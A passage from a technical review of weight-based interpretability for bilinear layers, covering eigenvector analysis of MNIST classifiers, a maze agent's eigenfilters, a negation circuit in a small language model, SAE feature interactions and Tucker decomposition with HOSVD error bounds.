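For $x_1 x_2$ this returns the factors $x_1$ and $x_2$. A large positive and a large negative eigenvalue of similar size are therefore a hint that the layer multiplies two different things, as in the negation circuit in the next section. With two positive and two negative eigenvalues, the factors are no longer unique. For instance, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - x_3^2 - x_4^2$ equals $(x_1-x_3)(x_1+x_3) + (x_2-x_4)(x_2+x_4)$, but we could also pair $x_1$ with $x_4$ and $x_2$ with $x_3$.

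### Equal eigenvalues

For $y = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ the matrix is the identity, so both eigenvalues are 1 and any perpendicular pair of eigenvectors gives the same function. For example,

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 = \Big(\frac{3x_1 + 4x_2}{5}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{4x_1 - 3x_2}{5}\Big)^2 .$$

The layer's weights determine the plane but not any particular directions within it, so the specific pair of eigenvectors a computer returns is an artifact of the algorithm.

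Exactly equal eigenvalues are rare in trained networks, but nearly equal ones cause similar trouble. Suppose a 2×2 matrix has 1.01 and 0.99 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its eigenvectors lie along the axes. Changing the off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.01 hardly affects the function, but it rotates the eigenvectors by 22.5 degrees. An eigenvector is reliable only if the gap between its eigenvalue and the neighbouring ones is large compared with the uncertainty in the weights. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether two training runs produce the same eigenvectors.

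### Classifiers for digits and clothing

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Their classifier uses a matrix to map the 784 pixels to 512 numbers, passes these through a bilinear layer with 512 hidden units, and computes ten class scores with a final matrix. Both matrices are linear maps and the network has no biases, so each class score is a quadratic form in the pixels. The eigenvectors therefore describe the whole network, which is much harder to do for a deep model. To draw an eigenvector as an image, the researchers mapped it back to pixels through the first matrix.

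For the digit 5, the four largest positive eigenvalues lie between 0.10 and 0.14, and most of the 512 eigenvalues are close to zero. The first two positive eigenvectors match the 5's top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two match its bottom part. On Fashion-MNIST, the leading eigenvectors detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

Negative eigenvectors matter as much as positive ones. In the spectra that Pearce and colleagues show for the digits 2, 4, 5 and 6, the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value is negative. Some negative eigenvectors are easy to interpret. For example, the leading one for the digit 4 highlights a stroke that would turn the 4 into a 9. But Pearce and colleagues describe the negative eigenvectors for the digit 5 as somewhat less intuitive than the positive ones, so the examples that are easiest to interpret cover only part of what the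 classifier does.

The decomposition can also explain single decisions. One badly drawn 5 received about equal positive contributions for 5, 6 and 8. The model classified it correctly because the negative terms lowered the score for 5 the least. The model mistook a 2 for a 7 because the image's flat top stroke and steep diagonal matched the leading eigenvector for 7 better than the eigenvectors for 2.

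#### How few eigenvectors are enough

In the earlier *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues used a smaller model with 300 eigenvectors per digit. Keeping only the ten largest for each digit, counting positive and negative together, lowered accuracy by less than 1%. This drop shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more eigenvectors. The later paper reports a drop of 0.01% with "only a handful" of eigenvectors but doesn't give the number. The second premise, that the tensor has simple structure, therefore holds for these classifiers, although nothing in the architecture requires it.

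#### Do different training runs agree?

Pearce and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 30 to 1,000, five times each. They compared eigenvectors of the same rank using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the top eigenvector, the average similarity over all digits was between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on model size, and was generally higher for larger models.

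The earlier paper instead searched each model for the best match to a given eigenvector. Among models with 300 dimensions, the similarity was about 0.9 for roughly the top five eigenvectors per digit. It fell to 0.5 to 0.6 between these models and models with 30 dimensions.

Two random directions in 784 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.04, so the agreement is far from accidental. That baseline is somewhat too low, though, because any two smooth patterns in the middle of the image overlap. Agreement between runs shows that the eigenvectors are reproducible, but not that they have a clear meaning.

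#### Noise and weight decay

Training strongly affects how readable a model's eigenvectors are. Without regularisation (measures against overfitting), the top eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the border, which are almost always blank. A few unusual training images are enough to create these weights, which have no effect on the output when the border pixels are blank. Adding random noise to every pixel during training penalises these weights, because they then add random variation to the output.

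Pearce and colleagues trained five models with increasing levels of noise, from none to a level that heavily distorted the digits but left them recognisable. In that order, the models' test accuracies were 97.6%, 98.1%, 98.1%, 97.8% and 97.2%. Moderate noise improved both accuracy and readability. In the earlier paper, adding noise before every layer raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%.

They also tried several other changes:

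| Change to training | Effect on the eigenvectors | Effect on the eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the pixels | Border pixels lose their weight and patterns look more like digits | More of them are important |
| Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights | Little effect | Fewer of them are important |
| Dropout, which randomly switches units off | No visible effect, even at rates above 0.5 | No visible effect |
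| Shifting the images by up to 7 pixels | Smoother patterns, with the same stroke repeated at different positions | More of them are important |
| Rotating or blurring the images | Broader or smoother patterns, but border pixels keep their weight | Not reported |

The paper's main text states that more noise leads to a spectrum of lower rank, but measurements in the appendix show the opposite. The measure is $(\sum_i |\lambda_i|)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, which equals 5 if five eigenvalues are equally large and the rest are zero. It rises with noise and falls with weight decay. The measurements are better evidence than the remark, so noise seems to make the eigenvectors cleaner but increase the number that matter. Having few important eigenvectors and having readable ones are thus separate goals, and each required a different training technique in this paper.

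#### A repetition with a modified layer

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, repeated the image analysis after putting a nonlinear gate back into the layer. Their gate is close to $z/(1 + |z|/2)$, so it leaves small values of $z$ nearly unchanged and compresses large ones. They computed eigenvectors as though the gate were absent. The leading eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a true bilinear layer, and no similarity was below 0.5.

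The gated layer's output is not a quadratic form, so it is no longer a sum of contributions from these eigenvectors. The close match suggests that the data largely determine the leading patterns, but we can't tell from it how much of the gated layer's behaviour those patterns account for.

Abohwo and Mosen also compared the accuracy of two-layer models. On MNIST, the bilinear model reached 97.8%, within about 0.1 percentage points of models with other types of layer. On Fashion-MNIST, it reached 84.6%, compared with 84.2% for a gated layer with ReLU and 86.8% for SwiGLU.

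### Testing the eigenvectors against a known answer

Patterns that look like parts of digits are only suggestive, because people readily see meaning in pictures. A stronger test uses a network whose task has a known solution. The toy task with a target image and its negative comes from a public challenge that Stephen Casper set in 2023. Contestants received a network that labelled MNIST images true or false, with one particular 1 as the target, and had to work out the rule. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it using several methods, the original data and a hint.

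The eigenvector method doesn't work on the original network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear one on the same task. They set $u$ to the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs. One eigenvalue was 0.19 and all others were at most 0.04 in absolute value. The leading eigenvector was a picture of the target, with one sign on the stroke and the opposite sign around it. This eigenvector alone was sufficient for the task. The remaining eigenvectors fitted quirks of the training data and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

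The task suits the method unusually well because a squared overlap is the same for a pattern and its negative, so a single square comes close to the challenge's rule. The researchers also knew the answer in advance. The result shows that an eigenvector can capture a learned rule when the rule is close to a square, but a rule such as $x_1 x_2$ would have been a harder test.

Pearce and colleagues also checked whether the eigenvectors affect the model's decisions. They constructed faint patterns from the weights alone and added them to the images. These patterns reduced accuracy much more than the same patterns with their pixels shuffled, and pushed the errors towards the digit the researchers had chosen. The patterns worked even on a model trained with noise. On a model trained without noise, patterns confined to the rarely used border pixels were enough to cause errors, so the border weights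 in the eigenvectors were a real weakness of the classifier.

This is causal evidence, since the researchers changed the input and observed the predicted effect, but it concerns groups of eigenvectors. The eigenvectors of different digits overlap, so an image of one would also activate others. To avoid this, the researchers computed each pattern from ten eigenvectors at once, and these patterns don't look like digits. An eigenvector can therefore resemble a 3 even though the pattern that most selectively activates it does not.

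### Convolutional layers in a maze-solving agent

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) extends the method to convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. A bilinear convolution applies two filters to each patch of the image and multiplies the results. We can write a patch of $K \times K$ positions with $n$ numbers (channels) at each as a vector of length $nK^2$. The output is then a quadratic form in that vector, with the same matrix at every position. The eigenvectors of this matrix are also filters, so the researchers call them eigenfilters.

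They tested this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They took a simplified version of IMPALA, a network for playing video games, and replaced its ReLU layers with bilinear ones. The new agent, Bimpala, matched and occasionally beat the ReLU version on the easy levels of the games Maze, Heist, Plunder and Dodgeball.

In the maze game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. To get a meaningful output direction, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict from the network's activations whether the cheese is at one particular position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. The probe has a weight for every channel at every position, and an SVD separates these weights into pairs of a channel direction and a spatial map. The researchers used the leading channel direction as $u$ for the preceding bilinear convolution.

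The top positive eigenfilter responded to many parts of the maze, but most strongly to the cheese. The top negative eigenfilter reduced the response to everything else without cancelling it at the cheese, so only together did they form a cheese detector.

This is suggestive, but the leading channel direction explained only 30% of the probe's variance, and it took 16 directions to reach 90%. Much of the information about the cheese also seems to bypass the layers that the method analyses. Probes found the cheese almost perfectly in the output of each residual block, which adds the block's input to the result of its convolution, but probes on the convolution's result alone scored only 0 to 69 out of 100.

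#### Two ablations, only one of them informative

Oozeer and colleagues also removed eigenfilters and measured how well the agent still solved mazes. When they kept two eigenfilters per channel, its performance was fully intact. Bimpala's convolutions have no output matrix $D$, so each channel is a single hidden unit and, by the formula above, has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. Removing the other eigenfilters would therefore leave the output unchanged for any set of weights, so the result is not evidence of simple structure. The researchers saw the two eigenvalues in their spectra and concluded that individual channels are not an informative basis. With one eigenfilter per channel, the agent still solved mazes but took more steps.

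The result for the final layers is more informative because the algebra doesn't guarantee that a few eigenvalues will be enough. There, $u$ is the direction for one of the agent's actions, which combines many hidden units, and the spectrum has many sizeable eigenvalues. Keeping only the largest for each action still preserved a success rate of almost 100%, so most of the spectrum was unnecessary for the task, as in the MNIST models.

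### Choosing an output direction

The method applies only when someone already understands the direction $u$. Outside shallow classifiers, finding such a direction requires either labelled examples to train a probe or recorded activations to train a sparse autoencoder. Higher-order SVD doesn't require choosing a direction, but its results still need interpreting.

The eigenvectors of a later layer can also serve as output directions for an earlier one. Pearce and colleagues tried this on an MNIST model with two bilinear layers. The second layer typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue for each digit, and they used each of the two corresponding eigenvectors as $u$ for the first layer. For the digit 6, sharp lines specific to a 6 raised the score, while vague shapes resembling a 6 lowered it. Based on images of the eigenvectors, they hypothesize that this helps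 the model reject near misses, which match the vague shapes but not the sharp lines. The procedure needs no data, but it produces a new list of eigenvectors for each eigenvector in the previous list, so the number of directions grows quickly with depth.

### Perpendicular by construction

Eigendecomposition of the symmetric interaction matrix gives perpendicular eigenvectors, even when the layer's natural parts are not perpendicular. Suppose a layer computes $(a \cdot x)^2 + (b \cdot x)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.6. The eigenvectors are along $a + b$ and $a - b$, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. Neither $a$ nor $b$ is an eigenvector, and keeping only the top eigenvector would merge them into one direction. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may be split between several eigenvectors, and that some eigenvectors may make sense only in combination.

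Whether two directions are perpendicular also depends on the coordinates. Suppose the part of the network before the layer doubles $x_2$ and the layer halves the matching weights. This rescaling, an example of gauge freedom, leaves the layer's contribution at $x_1 x_2$, but the eigenvectors now correspond to $x_1 + 2x_2$ and $x_1 - 2x_2$. Such rescaling preserves the number of positive and negative eigenvalues but can change their sizes and the directions of the eigenvectors. The agreement between training runs therefore suggests that training produces similar coordinates each time.

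One reply is that training itself may favour perpendicular parts. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, analyse an idealised case in which training moves $M$ smoothly towards a target matrix, starting from very small weights. Suppose the target's SVD has singular values $s_i$, and let $c_i$ be how much of component $i$ the layer has learned so far. Then

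$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = -(a_i^2 + b_i^2)(c_i - s_i),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ measure how strongly the current weights already point along that component. No other component appears in the equation, so the layer learns each one independently.

Nema and colleagues then trained small networks on the sum of two products whose directions were perpendicular, and retrained them on only one of the products. Bilinear networks dropped the unwanted product and kept the other at its full strength of about 60. Networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid reached only about 30. Networks with SwiGLU behaved like the bilinear ones, so this advantage doesn't require removing the gate.

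This supports the eigenvector method only where the task's parts are perpendicular, because the derivation starts from the SVD of the target. If the target is the sum of the overlapping squares above, the independent components are again $a+b$ and $a-b$. Nema and colleagues also warn that their results don't directly carry over to unstructured perceptual tasks, which would include recognising digits.

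### Several meanings in one eigenvector

Even a clearly separated eigenvector can represent more than one feature. In the earlier MNIST model, the second positive eigenvector for the digit 1 had a 1 with one slant in its positive region and a 1 with a different slant in its negative region, which is possible because squaring behaves like XOR. For the top positive eigenvector of the same digit, the three images with the highest activations were all 4s. A negative eigenvector that responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image probably cancels their contribution to the output for 1.

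The problem is likely to be worse when features rarely occur together. Pearce and colleagues imagine a dataset in which each digit occupies only one quadrant of the image. They expect single eigenvectors to contain a separate pattern for each quadrant. The algebra shows why. Let $f_1, \dots, f_4$ be the four patterns. If only one of the numbers $f_q \cdot x$ is ever nonzero, then

$$\big(f_1 \cdot x + f_2 \cdot x + f_3 \cdot x + f_4 \cdot x\big)^2 = (f_1 \cdot x)^2 + (f_2 \cdot x)^2 + (f_3 \cdot x)^2 + (f_4 \cdot x)^2$$

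on all the data. One eigenvector does the work of four, and the training data give the model no reason to keep them apart. The low rank that makes a spectrum look simple can therefore come from packing unrelated features together. Text is sparse in this sense, since any passage contains only a few of the many possible words.

One response is to interpret whole quadratic polynomials instead of individual directions. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) does this, which also avoids the arbitrary choice of axes when eigenvalues are equal. Pearce and colleagues suggest combining eigenvectors with sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Work on Bimpala suggests using data as well. Oozeer and colleagues found the eigenfilters hard to interpret from the weights alone, and the inputs that activated them most strongly were usually uninformative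 too. They made progress once they had used a probe to work out what to look for.

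## Interactions between learned features in language models

For the inner layers of a language model, Pearce and colleagues get their output directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They train one SAE on a layer's inputs and another on its outputs, then rewrite the bilinear tensor $B$ in terms of the two SAEs' features.

### Rewriting the tensor

An SAE has two sets of directions. Its encoder directions $e_a$ measure how active each feature is, and its decoder directions $f_b$ rebuild the original vector from the active features. If $z_b$ is the activation of input feature $b$, then $x \approx \sum_b z_b f_b$. Substituting this into the layer and measuring the output along $e_a$ gives

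$$e_a \cdot y \approx \sum_{b,c} \tilde B_{abc}\, z_b z_c, \qquad \tilde B_{abc} = \sum_{k,i,j} e_{ak}\, B_{kij}\, f_{bi}\, f_{cj} .$$

The activation of output feature $a$ is this sum, or zero if the sum is negative. (The paper's printed formula for the activation has the indices in a different order, evidently by mistake.)

The entry $\tilde B_{abc}$ is the weight of the interaction between input features $b$ and $c$ in output feature $a$. When $b \neq c$, the pair appears twice in the sum and contributes $2\tilde B_{abc} z_b z_c$. Entries with $b = c$ are self-interactions, the effect a feature has on its own. For a fixed $a$, the entries $\tilde B_{abc} = f_b^\top M_{e_a} f_c$ form the interaction matrix from the previous section, expressed in terms of the input features.

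The formula is approximate because the input SAE doesn't reconstruct $x$ perfectly. The reconstruction error also passes through the layer and interacts with every active feature, and $\tilde B$ leaves those terms out.

The language model in the main example has vectors of 512 numbers, and each of its SAEs has 2,048 features, so the original tensor $B$ has 134 million entries and the new tensor $\tilde B$ has 8.6 billion. Tarasov and colleagues consider the same change of basis for a bilinear version of LLaMA-3-8B, where $B$ would have 69 billion entries per layer and, with four features per dimension, $\tilde B$ would have 4.4 trillion. In practice we can compute the matrix for one output feature at a time.

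### Active pairs

A product $z_b z_c$ is zero unless both features are active. The SAEs allow only 30 active features per token, which form 465 pairs, including each feature's pair with itself. The other pairs, about 2.1 million, contribute nothing for that token.

The choice of features changes the interactions themselves. Take the two-input layer from the earlier sections with output direction $(1,1)$. Its symmetrised interaction matrix has rows $(3, -1.5)$ and $(-1.5, -6)$, and its output at $x = (3,1)$ is 12. Suppose a dictionary contains $f_1 = (1,0)$, $f_2 = (0,1)$ and $f_3 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. There are two ways to write this input with two features:

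| Input written as | First self-interaction | Joint effect | Second self-interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3f_1 + f_2$ | 27 | −9 | −6 | 12 |
| $2f_1 + \sqrt2 f_3$ | 12 | 6 | −6 | 12 |

The joint effect is negative in one description and positive in the other. The layer's weights determine the total, but how that total splits into interactions depends on the SAE. This ambiguity arises whenever a dictionary has more features than dimensions, as SAE dictionaries usually do.

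### The negation circuit

Pearce and colleagues describe one circuit in detail, from layer 4 of a six-layer transformer with bilinear MLP layers. The model has 33 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The circuit computes two output features, both active on negation words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One feature raises the scores of positive words such as "good", "safe" and "nice", and the other raises the scores of negative words such as "bad", "hurt" and "sad".

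The researchers call the first feature *not-good* and the second *not-bad*, after the phrases they help complete. For example, in a story that is going badly, "it was" might be followed by "bad", and "it was not" by "good". The two features' decoder directions have a cosine similarity of −0.975, so they are almost exactly opposite. An SAE needs two features to represent the two ends of one axis because its activations can't be negative.

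The largest interactions for the not-good feature resemble an AND gate. Input features that promote negative words interact strongly and positively with input features for negation, but both kinds have negligible self-interactions, so neither is enough alone to activate the not-good feature. A feature that promotes positive words interacts negatively with negation, so together they lower the not-good activation. These interactions between different input features are much larger than is typical for this output feature, for which such interactions have a standard deviation of 0.004.

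The eigenvalues are consistent with this interpretation. Two stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, whereas a random symmetric matrix of the same size whose entries had a standard deviation of 0.004 would have eigenvalues only up to about 0.18 in magnitude. As the previous section showed, a product of two different quantities produces a positive and a negative eigenvalue of similar size.

Let $v_+$ and $v_-$ be the two eigenvectors. Suppose a negative-sentiment feature has components $(0.4, 0.4)$ along them, a negation feature has $(0.4, -0.4)$, and a positive-sentiment feature has $(-0.4, -0.4)$. These components are made up for illustration, but the eigenvalues are the actual ones.

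| Active input features | Along $v_+$ | Along $v_-$ | $0.62\,(v_+ \cdot x)^2 - 0.66\,(v_- \cdot x)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.01 |
| Negation | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.01 |
| Negative sentiment and negation | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Positive sentiment and negation | 0 | −0.8 | −0.42 |

A single feature activates both eigenvectors about equally, and the two terms cancel. Adding negation to negative sentiment doubles the component along $v_+$ and removes the one along $v_-$, so the output becomes large and positive. (At one point, the paper describes the negative-sentiment features as positive, which contradicts the rest of its explanation.)

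Pearce and colleagues also projected two directions that don't come from an SAE onto the eigenvectors. One was the difference between the unembedding vectors for "bad" and "good", which lined up with the sentiment features. The other was the layer's input when the text is just the word "not", which lined up with the negation features. This is some of the best evidence for the circuit, because the match doesn't depend on how the input SAE happened to divide the space.

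The two eigenvectors only partly reproduce the not-good feature's activation. The correlation is 0.66 over all inputs and 0.76 over inputs where the feature is active, so they explain about 58% of the variance even when it is active. The other 510 eigenvectors account for almost all of the rest, since all 512 together give the layer's exact output in this direction.

The two eigenvectors matter less when measured by weights alone. If the input features cover the 512 dimensions roughly evenly, a standard deviation of 0.004 implies that the squared eigenvalues sum to about 4.2. The two outliers account for 0.82 of that, or about a fifth. The approximation works as well as it does because the relevant inputs lie unusually far along these two directions. The paper also proposes proving limits on a layer's output by measuring the weights that a circuit leaves out. Such a proof would have to cover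 the other four-fifths for any possible input.

Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, so the example shows that a readable circuit can exist in a language model's weights, but not how common such circuits are. They also didn't remove the eigenvectors from the model and check whether its predictions after "not" changed, so they haven't shown how much the model relies on the circuit. Their image experiments did include this kind of intervention.

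### A wider test on three models

To find out whether other features are similarly simple, the researchers repeated the approximation for many SAE output features in the TinyStories model and two others. Those two, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, were trained on about 32 billion tokens of FineWeb, a dataset of web text. In each model, the researchers chose a layer about two-thirds of the way through.

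With one eigenvector per feature, the average correlation between the approximation and the true activation was about 0.65, and it rose steadily with more eigenvectors. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. In a random sample of nine features from the largest model, the approximation often captured the highest activations well.

A second eigenvector can be essential, as it is for the negation feature. The eigenvalue with the largest absolute value is −0.66, so its term is never positive and can't explain why the feature becomes active.

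These averages are stronger evidence than a single hand-picked circuit, but they cover only inputs where the feature is active. With 30 of 2,048 features active at a time, the average feature in the TinyStories model is active on 1.5% of tokens. Pearce and colleagues exclude the remaining inputs because small fluctuations dominate them and generally lower the correlation. This is reasonable for explaining strong activations, but an approximation that is often large when the feature is inactive could still score well. That is unlikely for the negation feature, which has a correlation of 0.66 over all inputs, but Pearce and colleagues do not report averages over all inputs for the three models.

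The test also applies the eigenvectors directly to the layer's input, without using the input SAE, so it measures how many directions an output feature depends on, not whether anyone can interpret them. It supports the report's second premise, that the structure is simple, much more than the third, that the parts mean something.

### Longer autoencoder training changes the result

The low-rank result depends heavily on how long the SAE trains. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same layer of their largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. These SAEs had 16 features per dimension, compared with four in the main experiments. They then used two eigenvectors to approximate each feature that was active at least ten times in 100,000 recorded activations.

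| Relative training time | Mean correlation | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

Loss recovered measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's real output. It is 1 if the predictions are as good as with the real output and 0 if they are as bad as with zeros in its place. Both standard measures barely changed, while the mean correlation more than tripled. With the shortest training, the features fell into a low-correlation group and a high-correlation group. The low-correlation group gradually disappeared as training continued.

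All five cases used the same layer weights and differed only in their output directions, so "low rank" describes a layer together with a set of directions. High correlations also aren't guaranteed. The directions from the shortest run reconstructed the layer's output almost as well as the others did, but two eigenvectors approximated most of its features poorly.

Pearce and colleagues interpret the rise as a hidden transition near the end of SAE training. In this view, the SAE first finds directions that are good enough for reconstruction and only later settles on the ones the layer computes. If so, the correlation could test an aspect of SAE quality that reconstruction error doesn't measure. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, likewise treats good reconstruction from few features as necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE.

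Results from an ordinary transformer are consistent with this reading. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 using 10 million to 10 billion tokens and compared runs with different random seeds. With more tokens, the share of features that rarely reappeared across seeds fell at first and then levelled off above zero, while the share that reliably reappeared kept growing. Pearce and colleagues trained the SAEs in their main experiments on about 150 million tokens, towards the lower end of that range.

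But the correlation could also have risen because longer training changes which inputs activate a feature, and the correlation uses only those inputs. If a feature's activations become more spread out, the correlation can increase even if the feature's direction is no closer to anything the layer computes. Recomputing all five correlations on one fixed set of inputs would help separate the two explanations.

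*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that scores on two established measures got worse as training continued, which would absurdly imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The eigenvector correlation improves with training, but it was still rising at the last doubling, from 0.52 to 0.59, so any published value partly depends on when the researchers stopped training.

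### How much of the analysis comes from weights

The method replaces a data-based approximation of the layer with an exact calculation, but its features and their labels still come from data. The features can change between SAE training runs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match in a second run for dictionaries of 512 features, but only 54.5% did for dictionaries of 32,768. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that often fewer than half of the features recur, and recommends publishing their stability alongside the reconstruction error. Groups of features may be more reliable than individual ones. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) found stable subspaces even where individual directions differed. A second SAE might therefore divide the negation circuit's inputs differently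 but preserve the plane of sentiment and negation. Pearce and colleagues don't report repeating the analysis with another seed.

The layer's own hidden units could serve as features in place of an SAE's, but researchers disagree about how well this works. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes neurons as a poor basis for reading weights, because each contributes to several features in ways that depend on the context. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used them to trace circuits. Hidden units in a bilinear layer would have the further advantage that each is exactly a product of two linear functions.

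### Later work on feature interactions

Other researchers have studied feature interactions without repeating these experiments. In an August 2026 survey, Tarasov and colleagues count only three substantive works that use tensors to interpret language models, including the one by Pearce and colleagues. *TensorLens* rewrites an entire transformer as one tensor that changes with the input. *PolySAE* (2026) models interactions in the autoencoder instead of the layer, by adding terms for products of two or three features to the decoder. An ordinary SAE sums features, so it can't distinguish a compound concept from its parts merely occurring together. The extra terms increase the SAE's size by about 3% on GPT-2 small.

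In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) give more direct evidence that pairwise interactions matter. They removed combinations of SAE features from language models and measured how the models' behaviour changed. Accounting for pairs of features improved their ranking of untested combinations in all 18 model-behaviour settings. Adding up the effects of single features also worked better with SAE features than with randomly rotated axes in the same space. These interactions depend on everything the model computes after the removal, so they are not entries of a single layer's tensor. Repeating the comparison with rotated axes in the low-rank experiments could show how much of the correlation is specific to SAE features.

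## Tucker decomposition into shared subspaces and a core

An eigendecomposition handles one output direction at a time, and the user has to supply it. Tucker decomposition instead finds a few output directions and a few input directions shared across the whole tensor, along with a small core tensor that specifies how they combine. It requires no labels or recorded activations.

For a symmetrised bilinear tensor, the decomposition is

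$$B_{kij} = \sum_{a=1}^{p} \sum_{b,c=1}^{q} G_{abc}\, U_{ka} V_{ib} V_{jc} .$$

The columns of $U$ are $p$ output directions and the columns of $V$ are $q$ input directions. The core $G$ is a $p \times q \times q$ tensor, and $G_{abc}$ is the weight of the interaction between input directions $b$ and $c$ in output direction $a$. Both input indices can use the same $V$ here, whereas a general tensor needs a separate matrix for each index.

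The smallest sizes that make the formula exact are the tensor's multilinear rank. They are the ranks of the three matrices we get by unfolding the tensor, each with one index as its rows and every combination of the other two as its columns. For a bilinear layer, $p$ is the dimension of the space its outputs span, and $q$ is the number of independent input directions that affect the outputs.

A little noise in the weights usually makes all three ranks as large as possible, so we choose smaller ranks and accept some approximation error. For a layer with 512 inputs and outputs, keeping 64 directions per index reduces the tensor from 134 million numbers to about 330,000. If the layer has 2,048 hidden units, its three weight matrices contain 3.1 million numbers.

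### The higher-order SVD

The standard way to compute a Tucker decomposition is the higher-order SVD (HOSVD). Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs whose symmetrised slices are

$$B_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1.8 \\ 0 & 0 & 2.4 \\ 1.8 & 2.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 2.4 \\ 0 & 0 & 3.2 \\ 2.4 & 3.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

1. **Unfold along each index.** Writing each slice out as one row gives a $2 \times 9$ matrix for the output index. Placing the slices side by side gives a $3 \times 6$ matrix for the first input index. The second input index gives the same matrix because the slices are symmetric.
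2. **Take the SVD of each unfolding and keep the leading left singular vectors.** The output unfolding has one nonzero singular value, 7.07, with direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The input unfolding has singular values 5, 5 and 0, and we can take $v_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 0, 1)$ for the first two.
3. **Contract the tensor with these vectors to get the core.** Contracting with $u$ gives $0.6B_1 + 0.8B_2$, and contracting both input indices with $v_1$ and $v_2$ then gives
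$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 5 \\ 5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The multilinear rank is therefore $(1, 2, 2)$. The layer computes $z_1 = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ and $z_2 = x_3$, then outputs $10 z_1 z_2 u$. At $x = (1,1,1)$ the output is $14u = (8.4, 11.2)$, which is also what the original slices give.

### How far truncation can miss

Discarding nonzero singular values introduces an error, and HOSVD does not always minimize it. For a third-order tensor, the HOSVD approximation is at most $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ times as far from the original tensor as the best Tucker approximation of the same size.

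The proof compares both errors with the discarded singular values. Restricting one index to the kept directions gives a squared error equal to the sum of the squared singular values discarded from its unfolding, and restricting all three gives at most the sum of the three individual errors. Any approximation of the same size has unfoldings of the same limited ranks, so by the Eckart–Young theorem its squared error is at least as large as each of these individual errors. Their sum is therefore at most three times the best squared error.

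Fahrbach and Ghadiri (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for the Approximation Guarantee*, prove that no smaller factor would be correct. Their construction corresponds to a bilinear layer such as

$$y_1 = 1.1\,x_1^2, \qquad y_2 = x_3^2, \qquad y_3 = 2x_2x_3 .$$

Along every index, the singular values are 1.1, 1 and 1.41 for coordinates 1, 2 and 3. If we keep two directions per index, HOSVD drops coordinate 2 from each. That removes the output $y_2$ and the input $x_2$, which $y_3$ depends on, leaving only $y_1$ and a squared error of 3. Dropping coordinate 1 instead would remove only $y_1$, for a squared error of 1.21. If we lower the coefficient 1.1 toward 1, the ratio of the two squared errors approaches 3.

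HOSVD ranks directions separately for each index, so it can keep a direction for one index and discard the direction for another index that made it useful. Fahrbach and Ghadiri show that a popular refinement, which improves one factor matrix at a time, has the same worst case. Both methods may do much better on trained layers than in these constructions. The worst examples they found in earlier work had squared-error ratios of only 1.006 and 1.40.

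### Subspaces without axes

In the three-input example, the two nonzero input singular values are equal, so any perpendicular pair of directions in the same plane would do. Rotating $v_1$ and $v_2$ by 22.5 or 45 degrees changes the core to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3.54 & 3.54 \\ 3.54 & -3.54 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & -5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All three cores give the same layer, written as a product in the original core, a difference of two squares in the 45-degree core, and a mix of both in the 22.5-degree core.

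Every Tucker decomposition has this gauge freedom. We can replace $V$ with $VS$ for any invertible matrix $S$ and undo the change in the core. The tensor determines the subspaces that the columns of $U$ and $V$ span, but not the axes within them. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that Tucker factors and core entries are not directly interpretable.

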